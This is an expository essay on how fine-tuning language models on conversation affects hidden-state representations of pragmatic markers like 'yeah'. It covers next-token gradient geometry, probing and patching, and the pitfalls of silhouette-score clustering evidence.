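# Fine-tuning on conversation and the representation of pragmatic meaning in language models: what probing can and cannot show

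## Pragmatic meaning and the vectors inside a language model

Pragmatic meaning is the part of meaning that depends on what a speaker is doing with a word at a particular point in a conversation. The English word "yeah", for example, has several uses. In a recording from Derby, England, two men are going through a book. One remarks "here's Costa Blanca", the other says "yeah" to acknowledge that he is following, and the first moves on to the temperatures. In an American telephone call, one speaker says that something would have to be "a very close to unanimous decision", and the other replies "Yeah, I'd agree with that", which commits the second speaker to the same opinion. In another Derby conversation, a young woman says she dreamt that her child had a cabin bed, and her friend uses "yeah" to introduce an objection: "yeah but you haven't got a kid Poppy". The Derby exchanges are from *Yeah,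 but how?* (Gibb-Reid and Diskin-Holdaway, 2025). The American one is from Switchboard, a large collection of telephone conversations, and is quoted in *Lexical, Prosodic, and Syntactic Cues for Dialog Acts* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and colleagues, 1998).

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. It represents each occurrence of a word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers often take a model already trained on a large amount of writing and train it further on conversation. It is unclear whether this further training changes how the vectors for "yeah" reflect the word's different functions, or what evidence would settle the question.

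### The jobs that small words do

A word's pragmatic function is the job it does at a given point in a conversation. A marker is a short word whose main function is pragmatic. Backchannels are a listener's short responses, such as "uh-huh", that show attention or understanding. Fillers, such as "um", signal hesitation or hold the speaker's turn. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a stretch of Switchboard that contains both: one speaker hesitates in the middle of a phrase, "because the, uh, Boy Scouts", and the other puts in "Uh-huh". Discourse particles are also markers. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (Sheffield, Misra and colleagues, 2025) describes them as words that comment on the surrounding discourse or on a speaker's attitude, and uses "just" as its main example. All these terms apply to uses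 of words, so "yeah" is a backchannel in the exchange about Costa Blanca but something else in the other two.

Some words predict their conversational function better than others. In the Switchboard data of Jurafsky and colleagues, "yeah" was used 6,961 times as a continuer (a backchannel that invites the other speaker to go on), 3,304 times as an agreement and 1,596 times as the answer to a yes-no question. In another 4,773 cases, the speaker kept talking after "yeah", which the researchers counted as a bid to take the floor. "Uh-huh" is more specialised, with 11,704 uses as a continuer and 443 as an agreement. Always guessing "continuer" would be right for about 84% of the "uh-huh"s in these four categories, but only 42% of the "yeah"s.

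Philosophers and linguists usually contrast pragmatic meaning with truth-conditional meaning. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) cites the linguist Gerald Gazdar's 1979 formula that pragmatics is meaning minus truth conditions. Fillers fit this formula well, since removing the "uh" from "the, uh, Boy Scouts" doesn't change the claim about the Boy Scouts. Wang and colleagues define backchannels and fillers by two properties, that they are optional in this way and that they help manage turns.

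The formula fits other cases less well, and as Gvoždiak notes, scholars have revised it many times since. In "Betsy just eats chicken nuggets", an example from Sheffield and colleagues, "just" can mean that Betsy eats nothing else, and removing the word removes that claim. In "This pumpkin bisque is just delicious!", it only adds force. "Yeah" can also contribute content. When it answers "So you can afford to get a house?", removing it from a transcript would remove the whole answer.

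Even specialists can find it hard to decide which function a given "yeah" has, partly because a transcript omits the sound. One of Jurafsky's co-authors relabelled 44 Switchboard conversations with the audio. She changed only 114 of 5,757 labels, but 43 of those changes turned a continuer into an agreement. Gibb-Reid and Diskin-Holdaway wrote a decision tree for classifying "yeah" and gave linguistically trained raters the transcripts of 102 cases. The first rater agreed with the first author, who also had the audio, on 51% of them. Of the 31 cases the author had marked as backchannels, the rater marked none as backchannels and 22 as agreements. The "yeah" about Costa Blanca was one of the disputed cases. Discussion and a clearer tree raised the pair's agreement to 95%, but two later raters, working from revised trees, matched their consensus on only 81% and 56% of cases. Testing a model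 against such labels therefore partly tests whether it follows the labellers' conventions.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while "uh-huh" may take several. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Apart from information about position, this vector is the same for every "yeah", so whatever distinguishes an agreeing "yeah" from an acknowledging one has to come from later computation.

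A language model has a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token. A hidden state is this vector at one layer, the list of numbers that the model has computed for one token. The small English version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. LLaMA-3 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable weights, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A single "yeah" therefore has 32 hidden states in the larger model, so any statement about "the vector for yeah" needs to specify the layer and the occurrence.

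Context enters through attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. For the token at position t, the model computes a query vector qₜ. For each position s on which it may draw, it computes a key vector kₛ and a value vector vₛ. The weight on position s is

weight(t, s) = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all permitted positions r. Attention then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and the result goes into the update of the hidden state at t. Where the query at "yeah" matches the key at some token of a preceding question, much of that token's value vector flows into the hidden state at "yeah". (A real layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices.)

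Models differ in which tokens a hidden state can draw on. In a causal model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA-3, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is bidirectional, so each token's hidden state can draw on the whole passage. A causal model learns to predict the next token, while BERT learns to fill in missing tokens using the words on both sides.

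This difference matters a lot for "yeah". In the exchange about the cabin bed, the clearest sign of an objection is the "but" that follows "yeah". BERT's hidden state at "yeah" can include information from the "but", whereas a causal model's hidden state there depends only on "yeah" and the text before it. The causal model's state is therefore the same whether the speaker goes on with "but you haven't got a kid" or with "that sounds lovely", and it can at most hold grounds for expecting an objection. The bids for the floor in Switchboard raise the same difficulty, since Jurafsky and colleagues identified them by what the speaker did next. A yes-answer is easier because the question comes before it. A researcher who wants to know how a causal model represents "yeah" as the start of an objection may do better to examine the hidden state one or two tokens later.

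### Further training on conversation

Training a causal model adjusts its weights so that it gives high probability to the actual next token. At each position the penalty is −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), which falls as the probability given to that token rises. Next-token fine-tuning continues this training with the same penalty on a smaller, chosen body of text, here conversation. The model before fine-tuning is the base model. The penalty uses no labels for pragmatic function, such as whether a "yeah" agrees or acknowledges, so training favours a distinction between the two only so far as it helps to predict later tokens.

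Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes a lot of memory for large models, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training changes only A and B, and their shared inner dimension is called the rank. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B for their work on backchannels and fillers, using rank 16 on the matrices that produce queries and values. The query matrix in one layer of that model has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, while its two LoRA matrices together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Correcting the query matrix alters how much weight each earlier token receives, and correcting the value matrix alters what those tokens contribute. Because each layer passes its output to the next, a small correction in an early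 layer can shift nearly every hidden state in the layers above it.

"Conversation" covers at least three kinds of training data, and they differ in just the respects that matter for markers.

Transcribed speech preserves what people said in real time, including fillers and backchannels if the transcribers kept them. Examples include Switchboard and the HCRC Map Task corpus, in which pairs of people work together on a task with maps.

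Written chat is interactive, but people type their messages and can revise them before sending, so an "um" in a chat message is deliberate. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (Pilán, Prévot and colleagues, 2023) included one chat corpus, from online negotiations, and found that its feedback patterns differed from those in the spoken corpora, notably because of emojis.

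Developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot partly through supervised fine-tuning on assistant dialogues, which consist of written requests and model replies. The replies tend to be finished prose, uninterrupted by listener responses such as "uh-huh". Developers also commonly compute the next-token loss only on the assistant's replies, so a user's "yeah" serves as context but the model isn't trained to predict it. For these reasons, results from fine-tuning on telephone calls may not carry over to chatbot training.

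Most of the text a base model learns from is not conversation. A writer has no listener signalling attention and can pause for an hour without having to hold a turn. Even written dialogue leaves out most hesitations and listener responses. Screenwriters include a hesitation when it serves the story, and subtitlers, who have little room on the screen, keep the most important part of each turn. Engineers who prepare spoken data for language software often delete fillers as noise. *From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022) compared English conversation with English writing and found that the forms most typical of talk were "hm", "uhhuh", "um", "yeah" and "okay".

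Pilán and colleagues compared the amount of feedback in spontaneous conversation and film subtitles in eight languages. In English, 40–50% of spontaneous utterances contained a word from their list of feedback cues, against 10–20% of subtitle utterances. Because these words are ambiguous, the researchers also trained a classifier to label utterances in context. It labelled 10.8% of utterances as backchannels in spontaneous English and 3.7% in English subtitles; for Japanese the figures were 19.0% and 3.7%. In Norwegian the subtitle figure was higher, at 3.5% against 2.7%, which the researchers attributed largely to spellings that the classifier failed to recognise. They also found that dialogues written by GPT-2 models without fine-tuning on conversation were much closer to subtitles than to spontaneous conversation in how much feedback they contained.

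That result fits the view that base models have had little exposure to markers, but a model's output is indirect evidence about its training data. Wang and colleagues go further and write of the "absence" of backchannels and fillers from pre-training. They infer this from such output and from the words' places in the models' vocabularies, without counting the words in the training text. "Rare" is a safer word, though it describes some markers better than others. Forum posts, interviews and novels contain plenty of "yeah", "well" and "right", so a base model may have learned a good deal about those before fine-tuning.

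### Movement, availability and use

When someone reports that fine-tuning changed how a model represents "yeah", the report could mean any of three things.

The claim that fine-tuning on conversation changes how a model represents pragmatic meaning could mean that the model's vectors move. A researcher can test this by running the same conversations through the base and fine-tuned models and comparing the hidden states at the same tokens and layers. Movement is easy to establish but not very informative, since almost any change to the weights will move almost every vector. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on an equal amount of ordinary prose would at least show whether the conversational data contributed to the change.

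The claim that fine-tuning on conversation improves a model's representation of pragmatic meaning could mean that an utterance's function becomes easier to read from the model's vectors. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict labelled functions from a frozen model's hidden states. The probe should do better on the fine-tuned model than on the base model when tested on conversations that were not in its training data. It should also do better among occurrences of a single word, because a probe that only recognises "uh-huh" would score well on the Switchboard labels without any information about context.

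In the strongest sense, a model represents an utterance's function if its output depends on the information about function in its hidden state. Researchers cannot establish this by observation alone. They have to intervene, for instance by activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run and measures how the output changes.

Fine-tuning can change a model's vectors without making two pragmatic functions distinguishable, as a made-up model with two-number hidden states shows. In the base model, the hidden state at "yeah" is (1, 0) whether the speaker is acknowledging or agreeing. The readout, the later computation that turns the hidden state into output, gives the next word "exactly" a score of twice the first number and ignores the second. Fine-tuning then changes the hidden state to (3, 0) for both uses. The score for "exactly" rises from 2 to 6, but no probe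 of the hidden state could tell the two uses apart because their vectors are still identical.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning produces (3, 1) for acknowledging and (3, −1) for agreeing. A probe that checks the sign of the second number now identifies the function of "yeah" every time. But the score for "exactly" is 6 in both cases, and swapping one vector for the other doesn't change the output, so the model isn't using the difference. For the model to use it, the readout must change too. If the score becomes twice the first number minus the second, "exactly" gets 5 after an acknowledging "yeah" and 7 after an agreeing one, and swapping the vectors changes the output. The hidden states are still (3, 1) and (3, −1), so a study that compared only the vectors before and after the readout changed would find no difference.

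## How next-token training arranges the vector at a word

When a causal model has read as far as "yeah", it uses its final-layer hidden state there to predict the next token. Call that state h, a vector of d numbers. An output matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the row for token v is that token's output vector, wᵥ. (Most models also rescale h just before this step, which doesn't affect the argument.) The model gives token v the score wᵥ · h and converts the scores into probabilities:

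pᵥ = exp(wᵥ · h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h)

Let y be a list of V numbers with a 1 for the token that actually came next and a 0 for every other token. The loss L is, as before, the negative logarithm of the actual next token's probability. Its gradient at h, the direction in which a small change to h raises the loss fastest, is

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the full list of probabilities, so p − y is the model's error on each token. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, adds up the output vectors, each weighted by the error on its token. The result is the average output vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the token that came next. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the output vector of the next token and away from that average.

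### Three continuations of "yeah"

Suppose only three tokens can follow "yeah": an end-of-turn token, "but" and "I". Their output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Three occurrences of "yeah" all start with h at (0, 0), where every token scores 0 and gets a probability of one third. The average output vector is then (0, 0), so a step of size 1 moves each h to the output vector of the token that came next.

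| Use of "yeah" | Next token | h after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | turn-end | (1, 0) |
| Prefacing a disagreement | "but" | (0, 1) |
| Acknowledging | "I" | (−1, −1) |

The two acknowledging uses end up √5, or about 2.24, apart, while the first is only √2, or about 1.41, from the preface to a disagreement. The step lowered the loss by raising the probability of the actual next token from 33% to 67% in the first two cases and to 91% in the third.

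These distances depend on the output vectors. If the vector for "I" had been close to the one for turn-end, the two acknowledging uses would have stayed close. Fine-tuning may leave the output vectors unchanged. With LoRA settings like those of Wang and colleagues, the base model's output vectors determine the direction in which each continuation moves the vector at the word.

A real vocabulary is also far larger than a hidden state. In GPT-2, Wᵀ compresses an error on 50,257 tokens into the 768 numbers of h. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95–99% of the gradient's size lay in directions that Wᵀ maps to zero, across several model families including GPT-2 and Llama 3. They argue that this slows training badly. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) restricted the signal passing back to h but not the predictions, and concluded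 that his experiments did not establish that the natural compression does harm. He also notes that the part of the error that never reaches h still trains W. Whether or not the compression does harm, two continuations with nearly the same output vector pull h in nearly the same direction, so this pull does little to separate the occurrences of "yeah" that precede them.

### What shared weights change

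In a real model, h cannot move on its own. Training adjusts the weights, and the same weights compute h at every occurrence of "yeah", so a step that improves the prediction at one occurrence also shifts the others. For a small step of size η on occurrence i, the change at occurrence j is approximately

Δhⱼ ≈ −η Jⱼ Jᵢᵀ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at hᵢ, and Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives that records how each weight affects hᵢ. The product JⱼJᵢᵀ is large when the same weights affect both states in the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a formula of this kind, which it takes from Ren and Sutherland, to the way training on one prompt changes a model's prediction on another.

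Sharing features between contexts can reverse the result of the toy case. Let h = Ax, where x lists features of the context as 1s and 0s, and training adjusts the matrix A, which starts at zero. Each "yeah" has one feature of its own and one that it shares with other uses that have the same function. For the acknowledging uses, the shared feature might be that the other speaker is in the middle of a story. A training step on all three occurrences then moves each h by twice the pull of its own next token, plus the pull at any other occurrence that has the same shared feature. The acknowledging uses land at (1, −1) and (−1, −2), and the preface at (0, 2). The acknowledging uses are still 2.24 apart, but the preface is now 3.16 from the nearer one.

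The shared feature may also be unrelated to function. Suppose the first acknowledging "yeah" and the preface both come from talk about houses, and the model responds to topic rather than function. The same calculation then puts those two at (2, 1) and (1, 2), only 1.41 apart. The other acknowledging "yeah", which comes from talk about a different topic, is at (−2, −2), five units from the first.

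At the start of fine-tuning, the base model determines which features contexts share. It may already respond to useful cues, such as an unfinished story or a preceding question. If the weights stay close to their starting values, JⱼJᵢᵀ hardly changes, and the base model's similarities apply throughout the run. Earlier work often assumed that this happens. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep the weights close. Such fine-tuning would mostly spread the vectors out along distinctions the base model already makes.

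### The table of possible continuations

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the arrangement that vectors approach when a model trains for long enough on a corpus where some contexts share continuations. They start from a table S with a row for each token and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred matrix S̃, which they call the data-sparsity matrix.

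A corpus might contain three recurring contexts that end in "yeah". In the first two, "yeah" acknowledges what was said, and the speaker sometimes stops there and sometimes goes on with "I". In the third, "yeah" introduces a disagreement, and "but" always follows. With the rows in the order turn-end, "but", "I", the first two columns of S are (1, 0, 1) and the third is (0, 1, 0). Centring each column gives (⅓, −⅔, ⅓) for the first two and (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓) for the third.

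A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

S̃ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vector uₖ gives every token a position on a scale, and vₖ gives every context a position on the matching scale. The singular value σₖ measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each pattern a concept. The example has only one, with σ₁ = √2. It puts "but" and the disagreeing context at one end and the other tokens and contexts at the other. According to the theory, output vectors and hidden states both take their coordinates from these scales, multiplied by √σₖ. The hidden states for the two acknowledging contexts therefore point the same way, and the one for the disagreeing context points the opposite way. These directions depend on which tokens can follow each context, so under the theory two contexts with different functions would also be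 grouped together if the same tokens could follow both.

The model learns the concepts with the largest singular values first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show this for a squared-error loss, where the k-th concept jumps from almost nothing to full strength at a time proportional to 1/σₖ, the inverse of its singular value. They saw a similar order in a two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". Its predictions separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and finer groups, such as things that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. In conversation, a difference in function should likewise appear earlier if it changes the possible next tokens in many contexts than if it changes them in a few.

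S records whether a token ever follows a context, but not how often. The earlier paper *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives from this that the hidden states of contexts with the same set of next tokens converge to the same direction, whatever the frequencies. Suppose "yeah" ends the turn 90% of the time and precedes "but" 10% of the time in one context, and these percentages are reversed in another. The angle between the two hidden states shrinks towards zero as training continues. The model can still predict both correctly, because a separate component of each hidden state encodes the frequencies, and this component stays the same size while the shared one grows. The score for turn-end minus the score for "but" is ln 9, about 2.2, in the first case and −2.2 in the second. A researcher who compared the two vectors by angle would miss this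 difference, even though the model's output depends on it.

The theory rests on strong assumptions. It treats each hidden state as free to take any value, as in the first toy case, and it requires d to be at least as large as V. In LLaMA-3 8B, d is 4,096 and V is about 128,000. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that when d is smaller than V, a model keeps only its d strongest concepts, and they report a preliminary test of this on synthetic data. Their result on learning order also assumes that training starts from very small values, whereas fine-tuning starts from a base model that already predicts well. The theory is therefore a better guide to the arrangement that next-token training favours than to the one a particular fine-tuned model will reach.

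### Structure that appears early and fades

In a long transcript, the whole text before a given "yeah" almost never occurs twice, so each context has only one observed continuation. Two contexts therefore either have the same next token or share no observed continuation. Work on neural collapse describes the result of training in this situation if the labels (here, the next tokens) are equally common and the loss falls to nearly zero. All contexts with the same label end up with the same vector, and the vectors for different labels are all equally far apart, so the vectors no longer reflect any other resemblance between contexts. With eight labels, the cosine between the vectors for any two labels is −1/7.

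Yet language models do learn about kinds of context. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, investigated the puzzle by training small transformers on artificial languages. In their first experiment, each input consisted of an arbitrary identity number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle", and the correct next token was "Red_Circle". There were 800 samples and eight labels, from two colours and four shapes. As labels, "Red_Circle" is no more similar to "Red_Square" than to "Blue_Star". The researchers compared the similarities among the final-layer vectors with two ideal patterns, one based on shared attributes and the other only on shared labels.

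At epoch 30, the largest model's vectors were grouped by shared attributes, with red circles closer to red squares than to blue stars. For some models, the correlation with the attribute pattern came close to 1. This correlation then fell, and by epoch 10,000 the vectors had moved towards the label-only pattern. The larger models showed both phases most clearly. The early attribute structure also appeared when the researchers compared only samples with different labels, so it was not just a by-product of grouping by label.

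This happens because the weights are shared. For a simplified model without attention, the paper proves that the first training step moves the vectors in proportion to W(I + mBᵀB), apart from a small error. The matrix B records which attributes go with which label, BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share, and m is the number of samples per label. This is the calculation from the toy case with shared features, on a larger scale. With 100 samples per label, as in the first experiment, the contribution from shared attributes is much larger than the identity matrix I, which represents each sample's own feature. The proof assumes that the model starts with nearly equal probabilities for every label, so it applies to a new model and not directly to fine-tuning.

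Two other languages were more like real ones. In one, the categories of the subject and verb together determined the object, and some verb categories were much more common than others. In the other, the relevant word depended on a tree structure marked by brackets. In both, structure again increased early and later declined, but less completely. In the bracketed language, the groups were still faintly visible at epoch 10,000, and models with short vectors kept more of the structure than models with long ones.

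The patterns also varied by layer, with the label-only pattern generally strongest near the output. In the colour-and-shape language, the attribute structure could persist in early and middle layers after the final layer had largely lost it. In the other two languages, the upper layers often carried both patterns strongly, so the results don't support a simple split between meaning in the lower layers and predictions in the upper ones.

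### Long fine-tuning on a small corpus

The researchers caution that language models usually train on new text rather than the same samples thousands of times. Fine-tuning on conversation is closer to their experiments in this respect, because transcribed speech is scarce and developers often train on it several times. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained one of their models, a version of GPT-2 adapted to turn-taking, for 15 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

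It is hard to say how many epochs would be too many. The first toy experiment processed all 800 samples in one batch, so each epoch was a single update to the weights, and the attribute structure was clear after 30 updates. Wang and colleagues used batches of four, which gives many updates per epoch. The tasks also differ. In the first toy language, the categories fully determine the label, and in the other two they narrow it to a small class. A speaker who has said "yeah", however, can go on in many ways, so a model can bring the loss near zero on a conversation only by memorising what this speaker said on this occasion. LoRA and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) make that harder, and nobody has shown that a large model fine-tuned on conversation reaches a collapsed state.

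The results still suggest that, early in fine-tuning, the vectors for "yeah" in similar contexts should move closer together. This would help group them by function if the contexts share cues to function. With many passes over a small corpus, each vector should increasingly reflect what followed that particular "yeah" in the transcript. The vectors could then form tighter clusters than before fine-tuning, even as function became harder to read from them.

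Researchers could check for memorisation by saving several checkpoints and comparing the vectors from training conversations with those from held-out ones, since a memorised continuation can affect only the training vectors. Wang and colleagues used 80% of their conversations for next-token fine-tuning but computed their marker vectors on all of them, so most of those vectors come from text the model was trained on. We therefore cannot tell from their figures how much the model learned about markers in general and how much it learned about particular transcripts.

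### How far the next token reveals the function

In a causal model, no later attention layer reads the final-layer state, so its only use is to predict the next token. The final-layer vector at "yeah" therefore tends to reflect the word's function only as far as that function predicts the continuation. Suppose three uses of "yeah" had the following continuations, with percentages invented for illustration.

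| Use of "yeah" | Turn-end | "but" | "I" | Average step from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | 70% | 10% | 20% | (0.5, −0.1) |
| Agreeing | 60% | 10% | 30% | (0.3, −0.2) |
| Prefacing a disagreement | 10% | 80% | 10% | (0, 0.7) |

The last column uses the output vectors from the first toy case and assumes that all occurrences with the same function move together. Acknowledging and prefacing end up 0.94 apart, but acknowledging and agreeing only 0.22 apart. If acknowledging and prefacing uses were equally common, a model that could tell them apart would have an average loss 0.29 lower than one that knew only the overall percentages. For acknowledging and agreeing, the reduction would be 0.007, about a fortieth as much. That distinction is still important in conversation, because agreeing commits the speaker to an opinion and acknowledging doesn't.

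Other functions are easy for the final layer to track because of how researchers define them. In the Switchboard labels, for example, a bid for the floor is a "yeah" after which the speaker keeps talking, so a model that can predict whether the turn will end already has most of the information needed to assign the label. A classifier that detects this function in the final layer may be relying on little more than the next-token prediction.

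The format of the data can weaken the link further. Wang and colleagues put a special tag before and after each marker, partly to distinguish a filler such as "well" from the ordinary word. The tags also appear in the text that their fine-tuned model generated, so they were evidently in the fine-tuning data. The token after a marker was then always a tag, whether the speaker was acknowledging, agreeing or hesitating, so training directly pushed the final-layer state at the marker's last token towards that tag's output vector. If the tokenizer splits a marker such as "uh-huh", the state at its first piece is used to predict the next piece, and Wang and colleagues averaged over the pieces. Their final-layer vectors may therefore reflect a marker's spelling more than its function. Some information about function could still remain from lower layers.

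Those lower layers are subject to other pressures. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal for a hidden state into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token, the second from later predictions that draw on the state through attention, and the third from predictions that don't involve the state but change the weights that compute it. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, they found that the second and third parts made squares irrelevant to the next move recoverable from the hidden states. The model still represented relevant squares better, and the gap grew towards the final layer. By analogy, a function that matters only later in the conversation should be easier to find in a middle layer than in the last one.

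It is less clear how much language models depend on the signal from later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models with that signal blocked. On an artificial task that rewarded storing a result for later, the blocked models had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, depending on the version of the task, against 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. Ordinary training brought the error below 0.1 in every version. On natural text, blocking the signal made much less difference to small models, because the features that helped with the next token mostly helped later as well. The signal became more important as model size increased. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it in tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, yet parts of speech remained about as easy to decode as before. A word's position in the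 story, which relates to the text's larger structure, did depend on the signal. Neither group tested pragmatic functions, which could behave like parts of speech or like story position.

In conversation, the next turn often reveals how the other speaker took a marker, which is a good reply to the worry that next-token training neglects function. Conversation analysts rely on this when they interpret a transcript. After the acknowledging "yeah" about Costa Blanca, the first man moved on to the temperatures. After an agreement, he might have built on the shared opinion, and after a sceptical "yeah" he might have defended himself. Representing what the "yeah" was doing helps a model predict such responses, and conversational data contains many more of them than ordinary prose does.

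The reply is right about training as a whole, but it doesn't hold for the final-layer vector at the marker. When "yeah" is a complete turn, the next token marks the end of the turn, and the other speaker's response starts only after that. The response therefore trains the final-layer state at the turn-end token, along with the lower-layer states at "yeah" that the prediction draws on. The response is also an imperfect guide to function, since a speaker may carry on in the same way after an acknowledgement and after an agreement. A study that took vectors from the middle layers at "yeah" and from the turn-end token would have a better chance of finding what the model had learned from the response.

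## What clusters and plots of word vectors show

A researcher without labels for pragmatic function can still look for clusters among a word's vectors. If a model distinguishes several uses of "yeah", its vectors for "yeah" might form several clusters. On this reasoning, Wang and colleagues took the 15 most common markers in their English data and the 15 most common in their Japanese data, clustered the final-layer vectors of each marker's occurrences, and measured how compact and separate the clusters were. The measure usually rose after fine-tuning, which they took as evidence that the fine-tuned models distinguish a marker's functions.

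### K-means and the silhouette score

K-means is an algorithm that divides a set of vectors into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987) introduced in *Silhouettes*, measures the quality of the result. For a single vector,

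s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the vector's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A vector deep inside a compact, isolated cluster scores close to 1. One that lies equally far from two clusters scores 0, and one that is closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative score. A vector alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all vectors.

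Data with no clusters can score well. Take the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, which k-means with k = 2 splits into {0, 1} and {2, 3}. For point 0, a is 1 and b is 2.5 (the average of 2 and 3), so s is 0.6. For point 1, a is 1 and b is 1.5, so s is 0.33. The other two points mirror these, so the average is about 0.47, even though the gap between the "clusters" is the same as the gap within them. Three clusters score 0.125 at best, so a researcher who tried every k and kept the highest score would report two clusters.

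Adding more evenly spaced points makes the line look more clustered, because the score for its two halves rises toward 0.63 as the points fill the line. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) reports that researchers often treat a score above 0.5 as evidence of clustering and one above 0.7 as strong evidence.

The silhouette score is also undefined for a single cluster, because b requires a second one. Rousseeuw assumed that k was greater than one, and warned that clustering methods return k groups whatever the data are like. Wang and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 15 for each marker and kept the one with the highest score. If all the vectors for "yeah" formed one continuous cloud, this procedure would still have reported at least two clusters.

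### What vectors without groups would score

In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) ran k-means on simulated data sets of 2,000 points with six variables each. When the points came from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with uncorrelated variables, the best silhouette score was about 0.115. When the variables were correlated, which stretches the cloud, the best number of clusters was two and the score was about 0.26. K-means cut the cloud in half across its long axis and made the same cut on every run. Data with five real groups scored about 0.82.

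Wang and colleagues calculated error margins by resampling their vectors 1,000 times. For the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on English, with the neighbouring utterances as context, the average score was 0.291 ± 0.027. This margin indicates that a similar sample would give a similar score, but not whether the vectors form groups, since clustering would split a single stretched cloud just as consistently.

We also can't compare their scores directly with the 0.26, because silhouette scores depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose each of the four points on the line also has a dimension of its own, in which it has the value 2 and the others have 0. This adds 2² + 2² = 8 to every squared distance, so distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 3, 3.46 and 4.12. The same split now scores 0.14 instead of 0.47. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and discards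 the rest. Using it to reduce these points to one dimension produces an evenly spaced line again, and the score returns to 0.47.

The vectors of language models have thousands of dimensions. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) reviews how distances tend to become more equal as dimensions increase, which lowers silhouette scores even where groups exist. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the score for a particular data set before clustering it. A score of 0.3 might therefore be impressive for one marker's vectors but not for another's.

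Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would work if fine-tuning left the general shape of the cloud alone, since Wang and colleagues measured the same markers in the same number of dimensions before and after. But suppose all it does is halve the private values in the example, from 2 to 1. The score doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29, while the points remain evenly spaced along the direction they share. A rise of this size could therefore come from fine-tuning stretching a single cloud.

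A better comparison would use artificial data without groups. For each marker, a researcher could draw as many vectors as the marker has occurrences from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, in the same 100 dimensions. Running the same search over k would give a best score, and a thousand repetitions would show the range to expect without groups. The base and fine-tuned models would each need their own artificial sets. Two existing methods make similar comparisons and can give one cluster as the result. SigClust, a test described in *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), does this for a two-way split. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) proposed in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compares the spread within clusters with the spread expected under a reference distribution that has no cluster structure.

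The choice of artificial data can change the result. In *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras (2026) studied clusters among 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. The clusters scored higher than most clusters in Gaussian data (p = 0.036), but not higher than most clusters in data made by shuffling each feature separately among the khipus (p = 0.949). Shuffling keeps each feature's skewed distribution and removes only the relations between features, so Contreras attributed the first result to the skew. Vectors for "yeah" could likewise be non-Gaussian without forming groups.

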